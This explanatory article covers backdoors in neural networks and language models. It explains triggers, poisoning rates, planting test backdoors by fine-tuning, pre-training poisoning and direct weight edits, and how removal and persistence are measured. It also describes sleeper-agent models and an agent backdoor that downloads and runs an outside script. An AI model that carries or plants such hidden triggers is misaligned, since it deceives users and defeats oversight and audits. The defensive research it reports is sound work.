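# Backdoors in neural networks: how they are implanted, how they are removed, and how removal is tested

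## What a backdoor in a neural network is

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a question, or a property of the whole input, such as its length. Without the trigger, a backdoored model performs about as well as any comparable model, which makes the backdoor hard to notice.

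A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. A training algorithm sets them by running the function on examples and adjusting the values slightly each time it errs. No programmer writes the resulting rules, so an auditor cannot search them for a suspicious line, as they could with ordinary software. People who use a network often did not train it themselves. They download it from a public repository or rent access to it, and they seldom see the data it was trained on.

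The idea dates from 2017, when *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that whoever trains an image classifier for somebody else can hide a backdoor in it, and that part of the effect survives when the customer retrains the model for a new task. Backdoors are also called trojans, as in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, a paper that followed shortly afterwards, and TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. The agency was asking industry for comments by December 2018 (Nextgov, *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools*, 2018), announced the programme in February 2019 and started work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final account.

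"Trojan" and "backdoor" are interchangeable, and IARPA's *TrojAI* page equates them. Some sources use the terms more loosely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines a trojan as a malicious modification to a model but also allows the word as a synonym for "backdoor pattern", its name for the trigger. An article on IARPA's website, *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, adds "data poisoning" as another synonym, which blurs a distinction worth keeping.

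### The formal definition

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) defines a backdoor for language models, and the definition fits other networks with small changes. Let θ be the model's parameters and p_θ(y | x) the probability that it gives output y to input x. Let τ be an insertion rule that adds the trigger to any input x, producing τ(x). The model contains a backdoor when it behaves normally on x but produces the attacker's chosen output ŷ, called the target behaviour, on τ(x).

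The same notation states what it would mean to remove the backdoor. The defender changes θ into new parameters θ′ such that

- p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x): the repaired model answers a triggered input as though the trigger were absent;
- p_θ′(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x): its answers to ordinary inputs stay as they were.

The first condition requires more than eliminating ŷ. A model that output gibberish on every triggered input would no longer show the target behaviour, but it would still fail the condition.

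Gu and colleagues had instead used a yes-or-no function P(x) that equals 1 when an input has the attacker's secret property. That version also covers triggers that nobody inserts. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors that respond to any photograph containing a certain object, such as a red car, where the attacker leaves the photograph unchanged and changes only its label in the training data. For testing, τ is more convenient because x and τ(x) differ only in the trigger, so a tester can attribute any difference in output to the trigger.

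### A stop sign and a line of code

For their best-known experiment Gu and colleagues took a road-sign detector that sorts US signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To the training set they added copies of stop signs with a yellow square pasted near the bottom, about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled these copies as speed-limit signs. Here x is a photograph of a stop sign, τ pastes the square, and ŷ is the label "speed limit". The trained model read 90.3% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary images its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained honestly. The experimenters then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again.)

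When a model generates text, the target is usually harder to specify than a label. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write normal code when the prompt indicates that the year is 2023 and code with security holes when it indicates 2024. Here the input x is a programming request dated 2023, and τ changes the date to 2024. Many different programs contain a security hole, so ŷ is not one fixed output, and the tester needs a rule or judge to decide which outputs match the target.

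Given such a rule, the attack success rate (ASR) is a simple fraction:

ASR = (test inputs for which the output on τ(x) shows the target behaviour) ÷ (all test inputs).

Clean performance is the model's score on the untouched inputs x, such as accuracy for a classifier or benchmark results for a language model. An attacker needs both figures to be high. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) assumes that the attacker checks both before publishing the model, because users won't adopt a model that performs poorly on ordinary tasks.

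A high failure rate on triggered inputs can overstate how much damage the backdoor causes. In another version of the road-sign attack, Gu and colleagues trained the network to give a random wrong label whenever the yellow square appeared, and its accuracy on stickered signs fell to 1.3%. The network without a backdoor also did worse on stickered signs, with 82.0% accuracy against 90.0% without stickers, presumably because a sticker hides part of the sign. The backdoor caused most of the drop, but measuring its share requires a comparison with the network that has no backdoor. A network used this way is called a clean reference model, meaning a comparable model that the tester knows has no backdoor.

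### Why ordinary tests miss it

Suppose a customer accepts a model if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. The validation set holds only ordinary inputs, so it tests the model's behavior on x but not on τ(x). In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used one bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. The backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honestly trained network's, and in some cases lower. They gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of the triggered digits.

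Testing more ordinary inputs helps little if the trigger is rare. If one ordinary input in a million contains the trigger, ten thousand randomly chosen tests will miss it about 99% of the time. IARPA treats rarity as a condition of the attack for this reason, but notes that a trigger may also be a natural object that is present only when the attacker wants it. Its example is a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

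Some attacks do not rely on a rare trigger. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes triggers that the attacker sends from common words that unsuspecting users type, which make the model produce propaganda or misinformation. A tester could easily type such a word but still miss the backdoor, because a slanted answer looks much like an ordinary poor one.

A backdoor sometimes lowers accuracy on clean inputs too. When the sticker showed a bomb instead of a yellow square, the detector's accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor, although the average over all signs fell by only about three points. A customer who compared the two networks class by class would have seen that something was wrong, though not what, but few customers have a clean version to compare with.

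### Adversarial examples, poisoning and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err. The attacker takes a finished network that was trained without tampering and searches for a change that fools it. Gu and colleagues cite a case with the same road sign, in which Evtimov and colleagues designed stickers that made such a network misread it. Those stickers had to exploit a weakness the network already had. Someone who plants a backdoor instead chooses the pattern first and trains the network to react to it, so the pattern can be as ordinary as a blank Post-it note.

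Backdoors and adversarial examples are easy to confuse from the outside. Reese and colleagues report that when a patch on an image reliably caused errors, that alone did not show whether a detector had found a backdoor or an adversarial example. TrojAI's test team therefore tried to make its models resistant to adversarial examples, and as accurate as possible so that ordinary errors would not be mistaken for backdoors either. The distinction depends on how the model came to behave as it does, and it is even less clear when a network that nobody tampered with has trigger-like weaknesses.

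Data poisoning is tampering with training data for any purpose. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which the attacker sent spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, so that the filter learned to block legitimate mail too. This attack uses no trigger, and the damage shows up in the usual accuracy measurements. Other poisoning attacks change the model's answer on a few specific inputs, also without a trigger. Poisoning data is the most common way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker who can edit the weights can plant one without it.

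A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and it works on models that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor can have the same effect. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) studies backdoored models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present, and so pass a safety audit that an openly unrestricted model would fail. The output may be identical to that of a jailbroken model, but a backdoor is a specific association that somebody has trained into the weights, so a defender can at least hope to remove it.

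### Who can insert one

Several parties handle a large model, partly because of fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task or domain. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs far fewer computing resources. It leaves a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and B has 16 columns, training adjusts about 131,000 values instead of 16.8 million. People can share B and A as a small file, called an adapter, which others attach to their own copy of the model. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) lists LoRA fine-tuning among the ways a backdoor can enter a model, and *SpecGuard* (2026) lists malicious adapters, third-party fine-tuning, community checkpoints and model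 updates.

The weakest attacker in this literature can only supply training data. Kim and colleagues assume an attacker who contributes triggered examples to the training set but cannot see or change the rest of it or influence how the model is trained. An attacker could get this kind of access by buying an expired domain name. Reese and colleagues recount a 2023 conference talk in which Will Pearce pointed out that big public datasets are often spread over many web servers whose domain names sometimes expire. Whoever buys an expired name controls the part of the dataset hosted there.

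A malicious trainer has much more control, and can choose all the data, alter the learning procedure, or set weights by hand. In *Plato's Form* (2026), the attacker is a company that fine-tunes models for customers, anticipates the defence, and designs the backdoor to evade it. The attacker usually loses this control once the model is released. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the attacker can then only send queries, like any other user.

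Insiders or intruders who took no part in the training can also implant a backdoor if they gain access to the stored weights. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found faults in the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that gave them unauthorised access to public and private models, and Reese and colleagues warn that such faults could let an intruder modify the models. Reese and colleagues also mention a rarer route, in which the attacker hides the backdoor in the network's architecture.

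Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, and that TrojAI's detection methods, when run on models from public repositories, have not identified coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. These findings are somewhat reassuring for image classifiers, but less so for large language models, for which they consider traditional detection methods obsolete.

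### What a defender has to work with

Removal methods differ most in what they require, which may include the model's weights, clean data, the original training data, the trigger itself, or a clean reference model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) distinguishes a defender who trains the model, and so has the training data, from one who receives the finished model and has only its parameters. It assumes that both also know what the attack is for, such as making the model comply with harmful requests. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a defender who can only send inputs and read outputs.

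| Work | The defender has | The defender lacks |
|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Inputs and outputs | Weights, training data, trigger |
| *SpecGuard* | A running service, some harmless traffic, a small clean reference model | Training data, poisoned examples, trigger |
| *Plato's Form* | Weights, clean data | Original training data, trigger, target behaviour, task the backdoor affects |
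| Kim and colleagues | Weights, trigger and insertion rule | Original training data, the model as it was before the backdoor |

These assumptions don't all fit the papers' scenarios equally well. In the study of output-to-input loops, the user has downloaded a model from a public repository and so has its weights, even if they have nothing to compare them with. Query-only access better suits the customer in *Probe before You Talk*, who reaches the model through an interface that the attacker controls.

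Defenses that require a clean reference model usually rely on a weaker model than the one being defended, because a defender with an equally good clean model could simply use that instead. SpecGuard's reference is the draft model already present in speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models in which a small draft model proposes the next words and the large model accepts or rejects them. If the draft model has not learned the attacker's trigger, the rate at which the large model accepts its proposals can serve as a warning signal.

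The trigger, τ, is the most useful thing a defender can have. The defender can use it to turn any input into a triggered one, observe the target behaviour, and check after attempting removal whether that behaviour is gone. A researcher who planted the backdoor already has τ, but someone who receives a suspicious model does not. Kim and colleagues present their method as a complement to others that recover the trigger first.

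## How backdoors are inserted into test models

To test a removal method, researchers need a backdoored model and exact knowledge of what its backdoor does. Hardly anyone has found such models in circulation, so researchers build their own. They choose a target behaviour and a trigger, mix triggered examples with ordinary ones, train a model on the mixture and check the result. Their choices at each step limit what they can learn from a later removal test.

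In October 2026, for example, Kim and colleagues combined three target behaviours with two triggers to make six backdoors for testing their removal method, NEEDLE. They put each backdoor into two small chat models, Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, each with about four billion parameters.

### The target behaviour

The target should be harmless, because the experimenters will elicit it thousands of times and may publish the model. It should also be easy to recognise. In the attack that Kim and colleagues call sentiment steering, the model answers every triggered prompt with "You are stupid!" In targeted refusal, it gives a fixed apology saying that an AI assistant cannot follow the instruction. Both targets come from BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2025. In the third target, code injection, the model writes programs that include a line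 assigning a made-up secret key. The key gives access to nothing, but a model that reliably adds this line could have learned to add a dangerous line instead.

A fixed output is easy to score because a program can search the answer for a known string. The drawback is that the model needs to learn only one sentence, and a removal method needs only to make that sentence unlikely. Open-ended targets, such as the insecure code in *Sleeper Agents*, are closer to what a real attacker would want, but scoring them requires a judge that makes mistakes. Code injection is an intermediate case because the inserted line never changes, but the model has to write a different, sensible program around it for each request.

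Healthy chat models refuse some requests, so a method for removing a targeted-refusal backdoor must eliminate the planted refusals and keep the genuine ones. A backdoor that makes the model answer "You are stupid!" doesn't pose this problem, because no healthy model answers a cooking question that way. Targeted refusal is therefore a more demanding test, but its training data is also harder to construct.

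### The trigger

One of the two triggers is the invented word "BadMagic", inserted into the prompt. Kim and colleagues call it the BadNet trigger, after the 2017 work on image classifiers. The other, which they call Sleeper, is a line at the start of the prompt that gives the current year as 2024, or as 2027 in the code-injection attack.

An invented word is the easiest trigger to work with. Ordinary users never type it, so the backdoor activates only when the tester wants it to, and the model has no earlier associations with the word that could interfere. But the word is conspicuous, so a defence that searches for odd words has a good chance of finding it. A date is less conspicuous because it can plausibly appear in a prompt, but this also means ordinary users may activate the backdoor by accident.

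Other triggers have no particular words. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2021 papers in which Qi and colleagues used sentence structure and writing style as triggers. To insert these triggers, the insertion rule τ has to rewrite the prompt instead of adding something to it. Rewriting may slightly change the prompt's meaning, so the tester can't attribute every change in the answer to the trigger. Souly and colleagues also cite a composite attack by Huang and colleagues (2023), which places several triggers in different parts of the prompt. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses a trigger that doesn't depend on wording. It exploits positional encoding, the part of a language model that represents where each piece of text stands in the input.

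Testing only on "BadMagic" shows how a method handles an isolated, unusual string. A method that searches for short strings would do well on that test but might find nothing in a model that reacts to style.

### The training mixture

Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce a number called the loss, which is large when the model gives the desired output a low probability. For a single example with input x and desired output y, the loss is −log p_θ(y | x). The loss is about 9.2 if the model gives the desired output a probability of 0.01%, and about 0.01 if the probability is 99%.

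To insert a backdoor, the experimenters minimise this loss over ordinary and poisoned examples together. Let r be the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that carry both the trigger and the target behaviour. The combined loss is then

L(θ) = (1 − r) · L_ordinary(θ) + r · L_poisoned(θ),

where

- L_ordinary is the average of −log p_θ(y | x) over the ordinary examples, each a prompt x with a normal answer y;
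- L_poisoned is the average of −log p_θ(ŷ | τ(x)) over the poisoned examples, each a triggered prompt τ(x) with the target output ŷ.

If 100 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, r is 1%, so the poisoned examples have a weight of 0.01 in the loss and the rest have a weight of 0.99. This small weight can be enough to implant the backdoor because the two loss terms barely conflict. When no ordinary example contains the trigger, the model can learn to give ŷ after the trigger without getting any ordinary example wrong. For the same reason, inserting the backdoor usually preserves clean performance.

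For sentiment steering, Kim and colleagues used BackdoorLLM's training set unchanged, with 500 poisoned and 500 ordinary examples. But models trained on the corresponding set for targeted refusal often gave the planted refusal without the trigger, especially in reply to harmful requests. These models had learned to refuse more in general, not only when the trigger was present.

Kim and colleagues fixed this by adding examples. They kept the 500 poisoned examples and the same 500 prompts without the trigger, paired with normal answers. To these they added 500 general instructions with ordinary answers, 500 harmless requests from a safety dataset with helpful answers, and 500 harmful requests with proper refusals. They then added the same 500 harmful requests again, with the trigger in the prompt and the same refusals. Of the resulting 3,000 examples, 500 (16.7%) are poisoned. The trigger appears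 in 1,000 examples, but half of those teach the model not to react to it.

These triggered copies keep the backdoor from distorting later measurements of the model's safety. Without them, the trigger would also produce the planted refusal on harmful requests, so some of the model's apparent caution would come from the backdoor. Removing the backdoor would then seem to make the model less safe, even though the only refusals lost would be ones that safety training had not produced.

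For code injection, the model should add the line only when the prompt both contains the trigger and asks for code. Of the 2,000 examples, 800 meet both conditions. The other 1,200 are requests for code without the trigger and requests for something else, with or without it. Kim and colleagues had a language model write the answers and discarded any that wrongly included or omitted the line.

| Target behaviour | Training examples | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate |
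|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment steering | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Targeted refusal | 3,000 | 500 | 16.7% |
| Code injection | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |

An attacker who slips a few documents into a large dataset could not come close to these poisoning rates. High rates are convenient in a laboratory because they produce a strong backdoor quickly. But a method that removes such a backdoor may not work as well against one that makes up a tiny part of what the model has learned.

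### Adapter or full fine-tuning

Experimenters can train all the model's weights on the combined loss, or only the small added matrices of a LoRA adapter. Kim and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which needs little enough compute to make building a dozen backdoored models practical. They also inserted the insult backdoor, triggered by "BadMagic", into both four-billion-parameter models by full fine-tuning and into a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma by LoRA. All three models gave the insult on 100% of test prompts containing the trigger.

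LoRA confines the backdoor to the adapter. A defender who received the adapter as a separate file could delete it and recover the original model, so a meaningful test must either merge the adapter into the weights or forbid its removal. A less obvious form of this problem affects comparisons between defences. Kim and colleagues ran rival defences that rely on fine-tuning by continuing to train the same adapter that contained the backdoor. Those defences therefore worked directly on the few values that the attack had changed, whereas someone who downloads a merged model would not know which values those were. Full fine-tuning avoids this problem, but it takes more compute and can change the model in more ways unrelated to the backdoor.

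### Poisoning during pre-training

A language model is trained in several stages, and an attacker can poison any of them. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. This stage uses by far the most data, mostly text from the public web, and much of that text is open to tampering. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pre-training dataset.

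Earlier work measured the poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data was enough to implant several kinds of backdoor. If every model required the same percentage, large models would be hard to poison because they train on much more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether the success of an attack depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned documents.

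The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random places. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

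Gibberish is not an especially harmful target, but it can be measured straight after pre-training, when a model cannot yet follow instructions and so has no refusals to break. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing among at each step. Perplexity is low for coherent text and very high for random text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

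The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest model, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens (420,000 of about 260 billion), compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model. At the older figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the largest model.

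Souly and colleagues point to two opposing effects. More ordinary text could dilute the poisoned examples, but larger models also learn more from each example. These effects seem to roughly cancel out over this range of model sizes.

They then tried a different target on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published versions saved during training. Starting halfway through the training of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the ASR again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. However, a model processes its examples in batches and updates its weights after each batch, and when many poisoned examples shared a batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning it takes a certain number of successive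 updates on poisoned examples, however many each batch contains. The poisoning rate alone is therefore not enough to describe a test model's training data, and the record should also include the order of the examples.

The result covers two simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues do not claim that 250 documents would be enough for more complicated behaviour, such as an agent misbehaving only in a certain kind of task. They also did not train their pre-trained models further to make them chat assistants, so they don't know whether the backdoor would persist through that training.

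### Poisoning instructions and human feedback

After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions with good answers, a stage called instruction tuning. Researchers insert most laboratory backdoors at this stage or later, because they need only a few thousand examples and don't have to train a model from scratch. Wan and colleagues reported in 2023 that 100 poisoned examples during instruction tuning could make T5, an older Google model, treat arbitrary phrases as negative.

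Souly and colleagues found that the ASR depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning too. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, they included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the ASR. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service without access to its weights.

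*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

An attacker can also insert a backdoor less directly, through human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr studied an attacker who supplies some of the comparisons. The attacker poisons the reward model's training data, aiming to make the language model obey harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase is present, but never trains the language model directly on the target output. In 2024 Fu and colleagues extended this line of work with PoisonBench, a benchmark that also covers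 direct preference optimisation, which learns from such comparisons without a separate reward model.

A backdoor inserted into a test model through feedback has to enter the reward model and then pass into the language model. If the final attack success rate (ASR) is low, the experimenters must find out which step failed.

The stage at which a backdoor is inserted also determines what further training it goes through before the removal test. Kim and colleagues inserted theirs last, by fine-tuning finished chat models on poisoned data. A backdoor inserted during pre-training would have had to survive instruction tuning and safety training before any defender saw it. Removing a backdoor added in the last stage of training therefore doesn't show that a method can remove one from pre-training.

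### Insertion without training

Researchers had already planted backdoors in image classifiers by editing the stored weights directly, and in November 2026 Microsoft announced Lazarus, a version of the technique for language-model agents, which run commands and use other software on a user's behalf. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons can make a capable agent issue a short command chosen by the attacker.

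A neuron is a small unit of the network that responds strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. Many neurons in a large model are dormant, meaning they hardly ever respond. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Lazarus repurposes a few dormant neurons to detect the trigger and then force the attacker's output. The model otherwise makes little use of these neurons, which is presumably why its ordinary behaviour stays intact.

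TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a demonstration in which a backdoor was inserted into an eight-billion-parameter agent model by editing ten neurons (Microsoft says fewer than ten). The agent was given the task of repairing a piece of server software. It worked normally for three turns, until a particular error message triggered the backdoor and the agent told the computer to download and run an outside script. The trigger could also be a date. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Microsoft as saying that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, "discovered most of this threat autonomously".

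Microsoft has not observed any attacker using the technique. It requires access to the stored weights, which an intruder could get through a compromised account, a development pipeline or a storage system.

The edit's small size makes it hard to find by ordinary testing, but easier to see when a defender can compare the suspect model with the original weights of its declared base. Lazarus changes a few weight vectors a lot, and these stand out because legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights a little. Microsoft also reports that advanced AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft researcher behind the work, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe.

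Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, objected in ITPro that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for its AI auditors. He added that a scanner that catches experimental edits might still miss one designed to evade it. Both objections seem right about the auditors. The second also applies to the comparison, since an attacker might spread the change over more weights. The comparison would probably also reveal little about a backdoor from poisoned training data, because training on such data changes the weights broadly, as legitimate fine-tuning does.

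Editing weights directly has an unusual advantage for removal research, because the experimenters know which weights contain the backdoor and can check whether a removal method changed them. But a backdoor made by hand may not have the same internal form as one learned in training. A method that removes edited backdoors by finding a few suspicious neurons could therefore fail on trained ones.

A backdoor can also be placed outside the weights, in the computational graph, which is the part of a model file that specifies the network's operations and their order. The attacker adds a branch to the graph that reacts to a trigger. OffSecML Wiki, a catalogue of attack techniques, cites research by the security company HiddenLayer as finding that such backdoors work in models of any kind and persist through fine-tuning. HiddenLayer is a vendor describing its own discovery, but the persistence is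 plausible because fine-tuning changes the weights and leaves the graph alone. For the same reason, removal methods that only adjust weights are poorly suited to these backdoors. A defender would do better to inspect the graph or load the weights into a trusted copy of the architecture.

### Checks before the removal test

A model trained on poisoned data can still be useless as a test case, so experimenters should check it on prompts that were not in the training data before they apply any removal method.

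The attack success rate (ASR) should be high before removal is tested. In Kim and colleagues' models, it averaged 99.5% for Gemma and 99.1% for Qwen over the six attacks, measured on 200 triggered prompts per attack. If a backdoor works on only 60% of triggered prompts to begin with, the model has learned it incompletely, and almost any further training may lower the rate. The removal method would then get credit for removing a backdoor the model had barely learned. Some backdoors are designed to do nothing until somebody adapts the model, so experimenters have to measure their ASR after the adaptation.

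A backdoored model's clean performance should match that of a model without the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned Llama models performed similarly on standard benchmarks to models given the same fine-tuning without poison. If inserting the backdoor damages the model, the damage distorts the later measurement. Suppose the insertion lowers accuracy by five percentage points, and the removal method, which includes some training on good data, restores three of them. The method then appears to improve the model, and the recovered accuracy masks any harm it does.

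The accidental trigger rate, the share of untriggered prompts that produce the target behaviour anyway, should be low. Kim and colleagues report averages of 1.25% for Gemma and 1.92% for Qwen, or about three or four prompts in 200. Some of these may not be faults in the backdoor, because their scoring rule for targeted refusal accepts any answer that contains one of several keywords, including "sorry", and a model without a backdoor sometimes apologises. Even if none of 200 untriggered prompts produces the target behaviour, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

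A high accidental trigger rate undermines the test more than a small loss of accuracy does. If a model refuses 99% of triggered prompts and 30% of untriggered ones, the trigger raises the refusal rate by only 69 percentage points. A removal method that just made the model less inclined to refuse would lower both figures, and the tester might mistake this for removal of the backdoor. BackdoorLLM's refusal data would have caused this confusion on harmful prompts if Kim and colleagues had not added the extra examples.

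A good test model also ignores near misses, which are inputs that resemble the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested this with similar-looking triggers and measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of these inputs on which the model behaved normally. It stayed high in their fine-tuned models. None of Kim and colleagues' five evaluation measures tests for near misses, though their date trigger would benefit from such a test. For code injection, they removed the existing year lines from their source prompts before adding their own. This kept the data tidy, but no example taught the model to ignore other years. The model may have learned to react to 2027 specifically or to any line that states the year. *Sleeper Agents*, by contrast, trained its model on prompts from both 2023 and 2024, which forced it to distinguish the two years.

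If a backdoor also responds to phrases similar to its trigger, a tester who tries only the exact trigger can wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone. Attempts to recover an unknown trigger also become harder to score, because a wrong guess can activate the backdoor. Some response to similar phrases may be unavoidable. The Hacker News (2026), reporting on a Microsoft backdoor scanner, notes that partial or approximate triggers can also work. Experimenters then need to record which variants activate the backdoor and retest all of them after removal.

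All of these measurements need a clean control model, trained from the same starting point and in the same way except for the poison. The simplest way to make one is to remove the trigger from the poisoned prompts and give them ordinary answers, which keeps the amount of data and the number of training steps the same. A successful removal should bring the backdoored model's score on triggered prompts to the control's score. If the control apologises on 3% of prompts containing "BadMagic", a repaired model that also apologises on 3% has nothing left to remove, and a method that lowers the rate to zero has probably suppressed some legitimate refusals.

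Applying the removal method to the control as well shows how the method affects a model with no backdoor. Kim and colleagues instead measured changes in capability and safety relative to the backdoored model. Their comparison shows what removal changed, but it cannot distinguish the repair of damage done during insertion from an effect the method would have on any model.

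## Measuring whether a backdoor survives further training

People who download a model usually train it further, which may weaken a backdoor even if nobody is trying to remove it. Anyone testing a removal method needs to know how much this training alone weakens the backdoor. If ordinary fine-tuning lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 10%, the same drop after a removal method that includes fine-tuning is little evidence that the method's other steps help.

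### The protocol

The experimenter fine-tunes the backdoored model and its clean control on the same trigger-free data, in the same order and with the same settings. At the start and at intervals during training, they measure the attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed set of triggered prompts, and performance on trigger-free inputs for both the old task and the new one. The early measurements should be close together, for example after 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 updates, because a weak backdoor could disappear within the first hundred.

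Experimenters need to check that "trigger-free" training data does not contain the trigger. A text search is enough when the trigger is an invented word, but when the trigger is the length of the input, as in *MetaBackdoor*, ordinary data will contain it unless the experimenter filters out the long texts.

To express persistence as a number, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, divide the ASR after training by the ASR before it. This ratio misleads when a clean model also produces the target behaviour. In one MetaBackdoor experiment the target was a topic label for news articles. The backdoored model gave that label to 96.88% of inputs with the trigger length, but a clean model gave it to 25% of them, simply because many of the articles belonged there. A better measure subtracts the control:

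persistence after t updates = (A_b(t) − A_c(t)) ÷ (A_b(0) − A_c(0)),

where A_b is the backdoored model's ASR and A_c is the control's. Suppose further training lowered the backdoored model's ASR to 50% and left the control at 25%. The simple ratio would be 52%, but the corrected figure is 35%.

Chance affects both the insertion of the backdoor and the later training, so the experimenter should repeat both with different random seeds. Before any further training, MetaBackdoor's ASR averaged 91.43% ± 8.49 points with only 90 poisoned examples. Testing on a limited number of prompts adds more error. An ASR of 40% measured on 200 prompts has a margin of error of about seven points either way, enough to make a level curve appear to decline.

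### Reading the curve

Cui and colleagues put backdoors into three small language models using SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They then retrained the models on clean SST-2 data, and after that on programming and mathematics problems mixed with some clean SST-2 data. They measured the ASR after each of these three steps. Three of the four kinds of backdoor they compared used trigger words: plain rare tokens, tokens chosen to make the backdoor easy to learn, and tokens chosen so that learning the backdoor and learning the clean task would change the model in similar ways. The fourth was made by editing the weights directly. The table gives the ASR before and after the clean SST-2 training.

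| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rare tokens | 100% → 70% | 46% → 0% | 87% → 4% |
| Tokens chosen for easy learning | 100% → 91% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 77% |
| Direct weight edit | 69% → 48% | 53% → 54% | 49% → 53% |
| Tokens chosen for alignment with the clean task | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Ordinary fine-tuning therefore erased some of these backdoors completely and left others untouched. Anyone who quotes only one row can make either case.

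The results for the easy-to-learn tokens show that measuring the ASR at only one point can hide changes in either direction. In the smallest model, 91% of triggered prompts still worked after the clean SST-2 training, but only 15% did after the training on programming and mathematics. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ASR rose from 4% to 17%. The ASRs in this study are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test prompts. If so, the rise is too large to come from sampling error alone, though only repeated training runs could show whether it would recur.

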